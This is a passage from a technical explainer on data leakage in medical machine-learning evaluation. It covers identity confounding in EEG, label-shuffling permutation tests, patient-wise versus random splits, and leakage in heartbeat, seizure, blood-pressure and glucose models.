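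A result from one dataset and one network might be a fluke. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, repeated the comparison in two dissimilar groups. The first was 121 children, 61 of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who counted cartoon characters during the recording, and the second was 149 adults at rest, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. Aggul reduced both datasets to the same 18 electrodes, cut the signal into 2-second windows that overlapped by half, and computed 252 features for each window. Aggul then tested a random forest on the windows in two ways, with a random 80/20 split repeated ten times and with an eighth of the people held out at a time.

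| Group | Measure | Random windows | People held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADHD | Balanced accuracy | 95.59% | 60.98% |
| ADHD | AUROC | 0.996 | 0.663 |
| Parkinson's disease | Balanced accuracy | 92.02% | 56.17% |
| Parkinson's disease | AUROC | 0.994 | 0.675 |

The drop is about 35 percentage points in both groups. Plain accuracy would have shown a smaller drop. For Parkinson's disease, plain accuracy was still 68% on held-out people, about what a model would score by always answering "Parkinson's".

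The overlap may explain some of the inflation, but because the labels were fixed, it could only help the model by making the right person easier to recognise. Aggul also trained four kinds of neural network with a patient-wise split and averaged the results from each person's windows into one classification. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 73% for ADHD and 64% for Parkinson's disease, with wide confidence intervals. So the recordings probably contain some information about both conditions, but far less than the random split suggested.

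People are easy to tell apart by their brain waves. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) measured the signal strength in each frequency band at each electrode for 15 people, each recorded four times over 199 days. Differences between people accounted for 70.2% of the variation in these features, differences between sessions for only 2.4%, and variation from window to window for the remaining 27.4%. A model trained on the first day still picked the right person out of 15 for 75% of windows some 200 days later, compared with 7% by guessing. Testing on a later recording of the same patients therefore doesn't remove identity confounding.

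The same team looked at recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. They trained one model only to identify the person, then looked up the diagnosis of whoever it named. This gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000, although the model was trained without diagnoses. An ordinary classifier scored 0.9996 on random windows and still scored 0.939 on held-out people.

Identity confounding can therefore be complete even when the score drops only slightly, because there may also be a real signal of the disease. The drop in AUROC from 0.9996 to 0.939 still means that the model ranks 610 pairs in 10,000 wrongly instead of 4. Random-split scores are almost perfect for both this dataset and the Alzheimer's one, and only the patient-wise split shows that this model works reasonably well on new people while the Alzheimer's model doesn't work at all.

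### Shuffling the diagnoses

Sometimes a reader or reviewer has a random-split result and wants to know how much of it is recognition. Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a permutation test for this. The idea is to make the diagnoses meaningless while leaving people as recognisable as before:

1. Divide the windows at random into a training set and a test set, and keep this division throughout.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people. Each person's label moves as a block, so all of that person's windows get the same new label in both sets.
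3. Train the model on the training windows with their new labels.
4. Score it on the test windows against their new labels, and write down the AUROC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. Train and score the model once more with the true diagnoses, and compare.

In their illustration with four patients and four healthy people, one shuffle relabels persons 2 and 3 as healthy and persons 5 and 8 as patients, and leaves the other four labels unchanged. A model can't learn the disease from these labels, but it can still learn to recognise person 2's windows and classify them as healthy.

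If the shuffled scores centre well above 0.5, the model is recognising patients, and the distance from 0.5 gives a rough idea of how much. If they centre on 0.5, it isn't. The share of shuffles that score at least as well as the true diagnoses is a p-value for whether the model has learned anything about the disease beyond recognising patients.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They chose 11 men with the disease and 11 without it, matched by age, who had each recorded their voice at least 100 times. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUROC scores centred on 0.95. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier and more technical version of the paper, gives the score with the true diagnoses as 0.952, and 58% of shuffles did at least as well. A developer could therefore have reported a voice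 test for Parkinson's disease with an AUROC of 0.95 when made-up diagnoses would have worked equally well. In a screen-tapping task, recognition of participants was also strong, but only 1.4% of shuffles matched the true score, so the model had also learned something about the disease.

They then repeated the analysis with more people, up to 240 for the voice task. The shuffled scores fell, as in Saeb and colleagues' simulation, because one person is harder to recognise among 240 than among 22, but they remained well above 0.5.

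The 2017 version adds a formal test for recognition, which also shuffles the windows among people so that nobody is recognisable. It used 1,000 shuffles of the windows and 300 shuffles of the diagnoses for each, or 300,000 rounds of training. At an hour per round, a neural network would take 34 years to test on one computer. The simpler test, which shuffles only the diagnoses, is usually enough, and even one or two shuffles are informative if the score hardly changes.

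Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, did something similar with neural networks. They randomly assigned a new diagnosis to every person in four public datasets and retrained the networks. The table shows F1 scores for one network, a recent design called Medformer.

| Dataset | People | True diagnoses, random windows | Random diagnoses, random windows | True diagnoses, people held out |
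| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADFTD (EEG, three classes) | 88 | 97.56% | 97.12% | 48.72% |
| TDBrain (EEG, two classes) | 72 | 96.51% | 85.95% | 83.69% |
| PTB (ECG, two classes) | 198 | 99.90% | 99.69% | 69.93% |
| PTB-XL (ECG, five classes) | 17,596 | 88.02% | 71.15% | 59.97% |

In ADFTD and PTB, replacing the diagnoses with random ones made almost no difference. The last row shows that a large dataset does not necessarily prevent the problem. PTB-XL has 17,596 people and only about 11 windows from each, yet the network still scored 71% on random labels, where guessing would give about 20%. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to identify the person. The best network picked the right person out of 17,596 about 84% of the time, from a single second of ECG.

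Wang and colleagues conclude that in ADFTD and PTB the networks learned almost nothing about the disease. This goes somewhat further than the evidence supports, because if recognising the patient alone gives 97%, there is hardly any room for a disease signal to raise the score. In the depression recordings, recognition alone gave a perfect score, yet the disease was still detectable in new people. When the shuffled score is close to the true one, the random-split result can't show whether the network has learned anything about the disease. Testing that requires a patient-wise split.

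The test has also been applied to other signals. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a model trained on a random split of movement recordings identified every participant without error. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses in blocks to confirm that recognising participants had inflated their results.

### The case against patient-wise splits

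Not everyone agreed that the patient-wise split was the answer. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), published alongside Saeb and colleagues' paper, contains the views of two of the paper's reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Little's objections are the most serious anyone has raised, and some of them hold up.

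Little starts by distinguishing clustering from dependence. In Little's model, each person has their own distribution and every window is a separate draw from it. Windows from one person resemble each other, but once we know whose they are, seeing one doesn't make the next more predictable. This is called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) mixture model. Random splitting requires i.i.d. data, so it is legitimate under this model. Little supports this with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, in which the average correlation between successive recordings from one person was only 0.06.

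Under the same statistical model, the patient-wise split violates the assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution. If people differ, the people left out follow distributions that the training set doesn't contain. In the voice data, a statistical test found such a mismatch for every person left out, at least on the feature Little examined. A model that has never trained on an important part of the pattern will underfit, missing real structure, and its test error will therefore be high. So when the two splits disagree, the patient-wise error may be too high and the random-split error about right.

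The argument about independence holds if the device will only ever be used on the 60 patients in the study, because their peculiarities are then constants and their windows can be independent in Little's sense. But if the 60 are a sample of the patients who will one day use it, the peculiarities are random too, and two windows from one person share them. Among people with the same diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of b²/(b² + c²) between two windows from the same person, which is 0.8 for b = 2 and c = 1. Little's figure of 0.06 is consistent with this, because it measures whether recordings above the person's own average tend to follow one another, and so leaves out the average that the windows share.

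Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tested this directly in their 2017 paper by simulating Little's model. They gave 20 simulated people different averages, made everything else independent noise, and included no effect of the disease, so no model could do better than guessing on a new person. The random split still gave an AUROC of 0.89.

Varoquaux put the disagreement in terms of what the developer wants to estimate. Write Z for the person, f for the trained network and L for its error on one window. There are then two different quantities:

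error on new patients = E_Z[ E( L(f(x), y) | Z ) ],

error on a known patient z = E( L(f(x), y) | Z = z ).

The top one averages over people whom the study might have recruited but didn't, so all data from one person must go into the same set. The bottom one takes the person as given. It suits a device that learns from a patient's past to predict that patient's future, in which case every patient belongs in both the training and test sets. Saeb and colleagues pointed out in their reply that a random split would be wrong even there. The developer should instead hold out each patient's later data.

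For a diagnosis that never changes, a network's accuracy on patients it was trained on has hardly any practical use. The network can recognise a patient only if it was trained on windows from that patient labelled with the diagnosis, so the doctor already knows the diagnosis and doesn't need the device to make it.

### Underfitting

Little's point about underfitting is harder to dismiss, because a model trained on 11 people will miss a lot. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in their tapping data. With 22 people in total, the patient-wise results varied widely between splits, and the model often failed to detect the disease. With 290 people, it detected the disease much more reliably.

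Underfitting can't be the whole explanation for the gap, however. With shuffled diagnoses there is no real pattern for a model to miss, and random splits still gave scores around 0.95. More importantly, a device that underfits will also do badly on its customers. If the network has trained on too few people to cope with the next one, then a high error on the next one is the right answer. The patient-wise split reports a weakness of the device, and the remedy is to recruit more patients. (There is a small bias in the direction that Little suggests. If the maker tests a network trained on 42 patients and then sells one trained on all 60, the product may be slightly better than its test score.)

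Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi, in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, tested which estimate is more accurate on real recordings. They took 4,926 voice recordings from the same smartphone study, two from each person, and set aside a third of the people. On the rest, they estimated accuracy by cross-validation, splitting by recording and then by person, and compared both estimates with the results on the people set aside. For a random forest, splitting by recording overestimated accuracy by more than 25 percentage points and splitting by person by about 3. For a support vector machine, the overestimates were about 20 and 10 points. The difference between the two methods is striking in a dataset of some 2,500 people with two recordings each, because the model could have trained on at most one other recording of anyone it was tested on.

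### Leaving out one patient at a time

Little and Varoquaux agree that researchers rely too much on the form of patient-wise split that leaves out one person at a time. It is popular in small studies because it keeps as much data as possible for training. Little objects that people differ so much that the results vary widely. Varoquaux objects that a test set of one is too small to measure an error properly, and that running many such tests doesn't fix this. Varoquaux also rejects pooling all the predictions into one score, because each prediction comes from a model that trained on the other test cases. Varoquaux repeats the usual advice to hold out 10% to 20% of the data repeatedly, with a different random division each time. For a device meant for new patients, that should mean 10% to 20% of the patients.

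When each person has a fixed label, sick or healthy, a test set of one person contains only one class, so neither balanced accuracy nor the AUROC can be computed from it. In a study with 49 patients and 49 controls, leaving out one person also makes the other group the majority in the training set. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts the majority class would then be wrong for all 98 people, so a score far below chance can result from the validation method itself.

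### Fixing the confound

Little's last objection is that changing the split doesn't correct a model that has learned the wrong relationship between signal and diagnosis. In Little's view, the developer should find the cause and remove it. Varoquaux agrees that a different split can measure a confound but can't fix it.

Saeb and colleagues replied that, with a small enough group and a random split, even nose length would "diagnose" Parkinson's disease, or anything else, because it identifies people. They wrote that if anyone insisted on evaluating diagnostic devices this way, they would like the chance to bet against the shares of the resulting start-ups. They conceded that even a patient-wise split isn't strict enough when developers keep adjusting a model after looking at the test results, and recommended isolating the test set from the beginning or repeating the study with a plan registered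 in advance.

Identity is hard to remove from the signal because the disease is itself one of the things that distinguish one person from another. A method that made everyone unrecognisable would remove the disease as well. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has an effective way of fully separating the two during training. Even for simpler confounds such as age, the standard corrections can fail or leak information themselves. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) found that current methods sometimes failed to prevent the bias in models trained on brain scans of 1,865 people. *Confound-leakage* used regression to remove the effects of age, sex, education and depression from speech features used to detect ADHD. The AUROC should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, and the paper's other analyses suggest that the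 correction itself had leaked information.

The developer of a device meant for new patients needs the patient-wise split whether or not anyone fixes the confound, because it is the only one of the two splits that measures error on new patients. But Little is right that this split isn't sufficient. Little gives the example of a study in which all the healthy people are younger than the patients. A network could then diagnose by age, and it would do so just as successfully on held-out people from the same study, because they would have the same age difference. The Alzheimer's study came close to this, with controls ten years younger than the patients. If the network had scored 75% on held-out people instead of 53%, the split alone couldn't have shown whether the network was detecting dementia or age.

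## Heartbeats, seizures, blood pressure and glucose: labels that change within a patient

A patient with dementia has it in every window, but most monitoring devices track something that comes and goes, such as an abnormal heart rhythm, a seizure or a fall in glucose. For these devices, recognising the patient is not enough for a network to label every window correctly. A random window split still inflates the score, because the network can train on part of the same event that it is later tested on.

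In the patch's recordings, 10% of windows are abnormal, which could mean five ten-minute episodes per patient. A random 70/15/15 split puts about 14 of an episode's 20 windows in the training set and 3 in the test set. The network has then already trained on windows recorded close to those 3 and on the same patient's abnormal beats, which it won't have done for a new wearer.

Recognising the patient can still help if some patients have more events than others. Suppose 30 of the 60 patients have no abnormal windows and the other 30 have 200 each, still 6,000 in total. A network that only recognises patients could give every window from the second group the same high score and every window from the first group the same low one. Of the 54,000 normal windows, 30,000 come from the first group and rank below every abnormal window, while the other 24,000 tie with the abnormal windows. Ties count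 half, so the AUROC is (30,000 + 0.5 × 24,000) / 54,000 = 0.78, although the network can't tell an abnormal rhythm from a normal one.

### Heartbeats

Much research on classifying heartbeats uses the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a set of 48 half-hour ECG recordings from 47 people that a Boston hospital made in the 1970s. Cardiologists labelled every beat. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) count about 109,000 beats, of which 83% are normal. Another 6.6% are ventricular ectopic beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and 2.5% are supraventricular ectopic beats, which start above those chambers. Fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge, make up 0.7%. The rest are in a catch-all class.

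The standard way of separating the patients comes from de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004). They set aside the four recordings of people with pacemakers and divided the other 44 into two halves of 22, called DS1 and DS2, with a similar mix of beats in each. Developers train on DS1 and test on DS2. There is no validation set, so a developer has to take one from DS1, again by patient. (The separation isn't quite perfect. Recordings 201 and 202 come from the same man, and there is one in each half.)

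Li and colleagues trained a neural network designed in 2017 using this division, and again with beats assigned at random. The table shows the network's recall, also called sensitivity.

| Type of beat | Patients separated (DS1/DS2) | Beats split at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 9.7% | 90.0% |
| Fusion | 0.5% | 87.5% |

When the training and test sets shared no patients, the network found about 178 of the 1,833 supraventricular ectopic beats in DS2 and about 2 of the 388 fusion beats.

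A supraventricular ectopic beat has nearly the same shape as the person's normal beats and differs mainly in coming early. What counts as early depends on the person. In one of the recordings, such a beat came 0.66 seconds after the previous one, when the usual interval was about 0.8 seconds. For someone with a pulse of 91 beats per minute, 0.66 seconds would be the usual interval. A network trained on other beats from the same recording can learn what is normal for that heart. Fusion beats also vary between people, because each blends two of the person's own kinds of beat.

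Leakage is probably not the only reason for the gap between 87.5% and 0.5% on fusion beats. About nine in ten fusion beats come from two recordings, one in the training half and one in the test half of the patient-separated split. In that test, the network therefore learned fusion beats mostly from one person and was tested on them mostly in another. More patients with fusion beats might have raised the 0.5% considerably. The 87.5% still doesn't show how well the network would work on new patients, because it had trained on fusion beats from the same two people.

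Overall accuracy hides most of this. About 44,000 of the roughly 50,000 beats in DS2 are normal, so a program that labels every beat normal is about 88% accurate. Four of the six neural networks that Li and colleagues used for comparison were less accurate. Their own system, which combines a language model with tools for measuring the ECG, was 95.1% accurate, but it found only 32% of the supraventricular ectopic beats and labelled 354 of the 388 fusion beats normal.

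### Seizures

Brookshire and colleagues, whose Alzheimer's network did no better than chance on new people, ran a second experiment on seizures. They used EEG recordings of 14 people with epilepsy, in which an expert had marked 47 seizures over about 128 hours. They took all 47 minutes of seizure and matched each patient's share with an equal amount of that patient's other recording. They converted the signal into pictures of its strength at each frequency over time and cut these into 1.5-second windows. A network with a published design classified each window as seizure or not.

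The network's accuracy was 79.1% with windows split at random (95% confidence interval 78.8% to 79.4%) and 65.1% with whole patients held out (61.3% to 69.1%). Guessing gives 50%, so the network's margin over guessing was about half as large with whole patients held out.

Recognising the patient can't explain this drop, because each patient contributed as much seizure as non-seizure data. The network must have gained from learning what seizures look like in a particular patient, or from training on other windows of the same seizure. The average seizure lasted a minute, or 40 windows, so a random split puts parts of almost every seizure in both sets. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It would help to add a third test in which the network trains on a patient's other seizures but on no part of the seizure being tested.

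Even the 65.1% may overstate how well the network detects seizures. All the non-seizure data came from the beginning of each patient's recordings, while the seizures could come at any time. Anything that changes over a long recording, such as drying electrode gel or a sleepier patient, could therefore help a network tell the two apart. If it changes in the same direction in most patients, it would help with new patients too. The balanced test set also makes the task look easier than it is, because seizures took up only 0.6% of the 128 hours of recordings. A detector that misclassified 35% of non-seizure 1.5-second windows would raise about 840 false alarms an hour.

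Some developers instead train a separate detector for each patient, on seizures that a specialist has already labelled. Brookshire and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because every patient would need a large set of labelled recordings. For such a detector, the same patient can legitimately be in both the training and test sets. The smallest sensible unit to hold out is one whole seizure, because nobody will have labelled any part of the next seizure when it begins. If even a few of a test seizure's 40 windows are in the training set, the score measures how well the detector finishes labelling a seizure that a specialist has partly labelled. The developer should also hold out some of the recording before and after the seizure, because brain waves often change before a seizure and take time to recover afterwards.

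This leaves very little to test on. The 14 patients had an average of 3.4 seizures each, so a 15% test set would contain about half a seizure per patient. A developer would have to hold out each seizure in turn. If a detector finds two out of three seizures, that result is based on only three events, even if they span many windows.

The same idea works for other rare events. *Personalized machine learning models for noninvasive hypoglycemia detection* describes models that use smartwatch data to detect low glucose in individual people with type 1 diabetes. Each day or night with a low-glucose event served once as the test set, and the model trained on that person's other days or nights. The researchers would have preferred to test on the end of each recording, but that part might have contained no low-glucose events. As a result, the model trains partly on data recorded after the test period,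 which a real device couldn't do.

### Blood pressure without a cuff

A light sensor on the wrist or finger can record how blood volume changes with each heartbeat (photoplethysmography, or PPG). Many researchers have tried to estimate blood pressure from this pulse wave. Pressure has a peak (systolic) and a low point (diastolic) in every beat, so papers give an error for each, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

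Some of these devices need calibration with an ordinary cuff and others supposedly don't. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, compared five networks on PulseDB, a large public dataset. The best had an average error of 9.0/5.8 mmHg with calibration to the patient and 13.9/8.5 without. Calibration supplies the patient's usual pressure, which is useful even if the sensor is broken, so the smaller error doesn't show that calibration makes the pulse wave more informative.

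A simple model shows how useful a calibration reading is. Suppose people's usual systolic pressures vary with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and each reading varies randomly around that person's usual pressure with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. Readings across all people then have a variance of 15² + 8² = 289. A device that repeats the calibration reading has a mean squared error of 2 × 8² = 128, because both the old reading and the new one vary. It can do slightly better by moving the calibration reading towards the population average by a share of 8² / 289, or 22%, since a very high reading is usually partly due to random variation.

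| Method, with no pulse wave | Root mean square error | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always give the population average | 17.0 mmHg | 0 |
| Repeat the calibration reading | 11.3 mmHg | 0.56 |
| Move it 22% towards the average | 10.7 mmHg | 0.61 |

A calibrated monitor can therefore have an R-squared of 0.6 without measuring anything after the first minute. To show that the sensor contributes, a developer has to show that the monitor is more accurate than the repeated calibration reading, and preferably than the corrected version too. *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (2026) advises reading the results of calibrated studies as predictions of the change since calibration, which is easier to predict than absolute pressure.

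Adewumi and Oladunni (2026), in *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography*, made this comparison for 653 people. Each person had three cuff readings at the start and more at rest, during exercise and at a return visit, for a total of 7,879 readings. The models estimated blood pressure in people they hadn't trained on, using those people's first three readings.

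| What the estimate uses | Systolic error (mmHg) | Diastolic error (mmHg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration reading, repeated | 9.79 | 6.77 |
| Calibration and elapsed time | 8.43 | 6.47 |
| Calibration, elapsed time and pulse wave | 8.11 | 6.26 |
| Calibration, elapsed time, posture and activity | 7.92 | 6.26 |
| All of these | 7.71 | 6.13 |

The full model beat the repeated reading by 2.08 mmHg for systolic pressure. The pulse wave contributed only 0.21 of this if the model already included posture and activity, and 0.32 if it didn't. Elapsed time alone contributed more, probably because the participants followed a set programme, so their activity could be predicted from the time. Elapsed time would be much less helpful in daily life. Posture and activity came from the study's records, so a real device would have to estimate them from its sensors.

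The choice of calibration reading can matter even more. In an earlier analysis of 168 people, Adewumi and Oladunni reduced the systolic error by 2.07 mmHg in several steps. About 84% of the reduction came from calibrating with the most recent cuff reading instead of the initial readings. That reading was sometimes only minutes old, and a monitor meant to replace the cuff won't have it.

A model can beat the repeated reading while gaining little from the pulse wave. Adewumi and Oladunni also tested a model on 227 patients during surgery, when blood pressure changes a lot. Repeating the early readings gave a systolic error of 25.3 mmHg. A model without the pulse wave reduced this to 15.8 mmHg using those readings, the time, the patient's age and sex, and whether they had high blood pressure. Adding the pulse wave reduced the error only slightly more, to 15.4 mmHg.

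In some studies, "calibration" doesn't involve a cuff reading from the test patient at all. Mathew, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods*, ran "calibration-based" and "calibration-free" tests on healthy adults, with networks whose only inputs were the pulse wave and, in some versions, the person's age, sex and body mass index. Their training set has 529 people and the calibration-based test set 512, with identical average age and body mass index. The test apparently reuses the training patients. (If so, the stated total of 1,103 adults counts 512 people twice.)

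The results fit this reading. Adding age, sex and body mass index to one network cut its systolic error by 21% in the calibration-based test, from 6.01 to 4.75 mmHg, but by less than 1% on new people, from 6.39 to 6.34 mmHg. Those three facts nearly identify one person among 529, so the network could have used them to look up that person's usual pressure. Mathew and colleagues suspect that the network overfit to the demographic patterns of individual subjects. They nevertheless conclude from the 4.75 mmHg error that it is accurate enough for home use, although home users will be people it was not trained on.

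On new people, the same network's diastolic R-squared was 0.00, so it did no better than predicting the average every time. Diastolic pressure in this group had a standard deviation of only 5.5 mmHg, so predicting the average would meet the numerical limits the paper takes from the blood-pressure standard, a mean error below 5 mmHg and a standard deviation below 8 mmHg.

Developers need a patient-wise split whether they sell a blood pressure monitor as calibration-free or calibrated. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) treats this split as the minimum for any claim about new users. When tested, a calibrated monitor should receive the new patient's cuff readings as an input, as it will in use, while the patient's other data stay out of training.

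### Forecasting glucose

A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading under the skin, typically every five minutes. Forecasting software uses past readings to predict glucose half an hour or an hour ahead, so that the wearer or an insulin pump can act in time. The software can legitimately use the wearer's own earlier readings, but using readings from after the time of the forecast would be data leakage.

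A random window split leaks test readings into training. If a test window's target is the glucose level at 9:00, training windows that start a little later contain the 9:00 reading as an input, and others have the 8:55 and 9:05 readings as their targets. A chronological split prevents this, and *Deep Multi-Output Forecasting* (2018) preferred it to a random one because it is closer to how the model will work in practice. *PMB-NN* (2026) splits each patient's windows chronologically, using the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. Because its forecasts reach two hours ahead, it also removes windows near each border if their target falls in the next set.

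Glucose usually changes little in a few minutes, so even a crude forecast can have a small error. The standard baseline assumes the last value continues. Another extends the recent slope in a straight line. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared both with six trained models, using public data from people with type 1 diabetes. The table gives root mean square errors in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

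| Minutes ahead | Last value continues | Slope continues | Best network | Best network as a share of last value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 15 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 69% |
| 30 | 26.3 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 76% |
| 60 | 41.5 | 60.9 | 33.2 | 80% |

The network's error of 3.6 at five minutes is less impressive than it sounds, because repeating the last value gives 5.7. The network's advantage shrinks from 37% at five minutes to 20% at an hour, because glucose an hour ahead depends more on things that haven't happened yet. The slope is a better baseline than the last value at short horizons and a much worse one at long ones. In the lowest glucose range, where a missed warning is most dangerous, the slope beat the best network at horizons up to 30 minutes.

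"One hour ahead" can mean scoring only the forecast for the sixtieth minute, as the table does, or all twelve forecasts from the fifth minute to the sixtieth. Pooling the best network's errors over all twelve steps gives 22.2 mg/dL instead of 33.2.

Another reason raw errors are hard to compare between datasets is that some people's glucose is harder to predict. In *GlucoAgent* (2026), the error from repeating the last value for 30 minutes was about 14 mg/dL in one dataset and 25 in another. In *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), a forecaster called Glimmer had a 30-minute error of 16.6 in one clinical trial and 27.3 in a trial of young children. Jeffries and colleagues cite a published one-hour error of 15.4 for a network called Gluformer, but when they trained it on their own data, the error was 36.4. The difference could come from the people, the scoring or the training, and we can't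 tell which from the published number alone.

Dividing by the baseline removes much of this problem. Jeffries and colleagues tested their models both on new patients and on later data from patients in the training set. At 30 minutes, the best network's error was 20.06 on new patients and 19.70 on known ones. The error of the last-value baseline was also lower for known patients, at 25.94 against 26.42. The network's error was 75.9% of the baseline in both groups, so there is no sign that training on a patient's earlier months helped. These models weren't designed to personalise, and each forecast could already use up to 15 hours of recent readings.

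Estimating glucose with a smartwatch that has no glucose sensor is much harder, because there is no last value to repeat. Beten, Lococco and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Cross-Subject Glucose Prediction*, trained ten models on wristband data, each on a single person, and tested them on five other people. The average error for each test person was 1.17 to 1.51 times the standard deviation of that person's glucose. Always predicting the person's own average would score exactly 1. This baseline is demanding, because a watch wouldn't have a new wearer's average. A model trained on all ten people together might also have done better. Still, these models showed no ability to track changes in a new person's glucose.

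Random splits are especially misleading for devices that estimate blood glucose from a pulse wave. In *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation* (2026), each laboratory measurement labels a 16-minute stretch of pulse wave, so all windows cut from that stretch have the same glucose value. A random split can put some of these windows in the training set and others in the test set. As with the watermelons, the network then only has to identify the stretch to predict the test label.

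### What the device will have

A patient's past data are legitimate in a test if the device will have them, in the same form, at the moment it makes its prediction. For the devices in this section, that works out as follows:

| Device | Wearer's data it will have | Data that would leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhythm patch for new wearers | The ECG so far, unlabelled | Any of the wearer's labelled beats |
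| Seizure detector for one patient | Earlier seizures, labelled by a specialist | Labelled windows from the seizure in the test |
| Blood-pressure monitor calibrated once | The initial cuff readings | Later cuff readings |
| Glucose forecaster | Readings up to now | Any later reading |

Which inputs a model can use depends on how people will use the device as well as on the signal. Li and colleagues' heartbeat system uses the interval to the next beat as one of its inputs. That is fine for its stated purpose of reviewing recordings afterwards, but an alarm that had to classify each beat immediately couldn't use that interval.

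Filling gaps in a recording can also leak later data into a model's inputs. Suppose a glucose monitor reads 100 mg/dL at 8:00, loses contact, and reads 160 at 8:30. A developer who draws a straight line across the gap gets 130 for 8:15. A forecast made at 8:15 that repeats the last value is then 30 too low at 8:30. A device in real use would have only the 100, so its forecast would be 60 too low. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* warns against this and recommends filling short gaps in the inputs from past readings only, and scoring forecasts only against glucose values that the sensor recorded. Jeffries and colleagues filled gaps of up to 30 minutes with straight lines, so some of their reported errors may be slightly too small. The baseline benefits too, so the comparison with it is more trustworthy than the errors themselves.

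The amount of past data from each patient also matters. In the chronological test in *PMB-NN*, patients had a median of 22 days of recordings before the test period, but a new customer has none. The researchers therefore also trained their model on only the first 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 days and tested it on the same later windows. A manufacturer that promises personal forecasts after three days needs the result for the model trained on three days of data.

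## Leakage that remains after patients are separated

Even when all of a patient's windows go into the same set, the test score can be too high if the developer processed all the data together before splitting it, if the network had already been trained on the test recordings elsewhere, or if the patients or test cases were badly chosen.

### Processing before the split

Developers usually rescale signals, fill gaps and select the most useful computed features before training. Any step that estimates something from many patients has to come after the split and use only the training patients, because otherwise the test patients' data influence the model. A step that processes each window on its own can come before or after the split.

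Feature selection can do the most damage because it uses the diagnoses. Suppose 30 of the 60 patients have the lasting heart disease that one version of the patch diagnoses. A program computes 5,000 features from each patient's night. The developer doesn't know that all of them are noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent of each other and of the disease. The developer keeps the 20 features that differ most between the sick and the healthy, and only then runs five-fold cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the patients each time.

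For a noise feature, the difference between the averages of two groups of 30 has a standard deviation of √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.26. The 20 largest of 5,000 such differences are about 3.2 standard deviations from zero on average, or 0.82. Now let the model add up the 20 features, flipping the sign of those that are lower in the sick. The two groups' totals lie 20 × 0.82 = 16.4 apart, while the totals within a group have a standard deviation of √20 = 4.5. A cut-off halfway between the groups classifies a share of

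Φ( 16.4 / (2 × 4.5) ) = Φ(1.8) = 97%

of held-out patients correctly, although nothing in the data relates to the disease. Cross-validation never tested a model on a patient it had trained on, but every held-out patient had already helped to choose the 20 features. If the developer selects the features afresh in each round, from that round's training patients only, the expected accuracy is 50%. More patients reduce the error without removing it. With 600 patients, the same mistake gives 72%.

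*Blood Pressure Estimation for Hemodynamic Monitoring Using Reduced Photoplethysmography Features* describes the safe order. The researchers set aside 20 of 100 patients first, then selected pulse-wave features and tuned their models on the other 80. The same principle applies to other steps:

| Step | Order that leaks | Order that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | Compute the mean and standard deviation from all patients, then split | Split, compute them from training patients, apply them to everyone |
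| Filling in missing values | Compute the fill-in value from all patients, then split | Split, compute it from training patients, use it for everyone |
| Feature selection | Select on all patients, then split | Split, select on training patients |
| Synthetic oversampling | Create synthetic examples, then split | Split, create them from training patients for the training set only |

Including test patients when calculating the scaling usually does little harm, because scaling doesn't use the labels. If 42 of the 60 patients are in the training set, adding the other 18 typically moves a feature's average by only 0.08 of the standard deviation between patients. Filling in missing values also usually does little harm, unless the developer fills each gap with the average for that patient's diagnosis. If the average resting heart rate is 74 in sick patients and 68 in healthy ones, a test patient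 with no recorded heart rate gets exactly 74 or 68, and the network can infer the diagnosis from that number.

Software can ensure that the data are split before preprocessing values are calculated. Ugail, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG*, used a pipeline tool that estimates scaling and fill-in values for missing data from the training participants and applies them unchanged to the rest.

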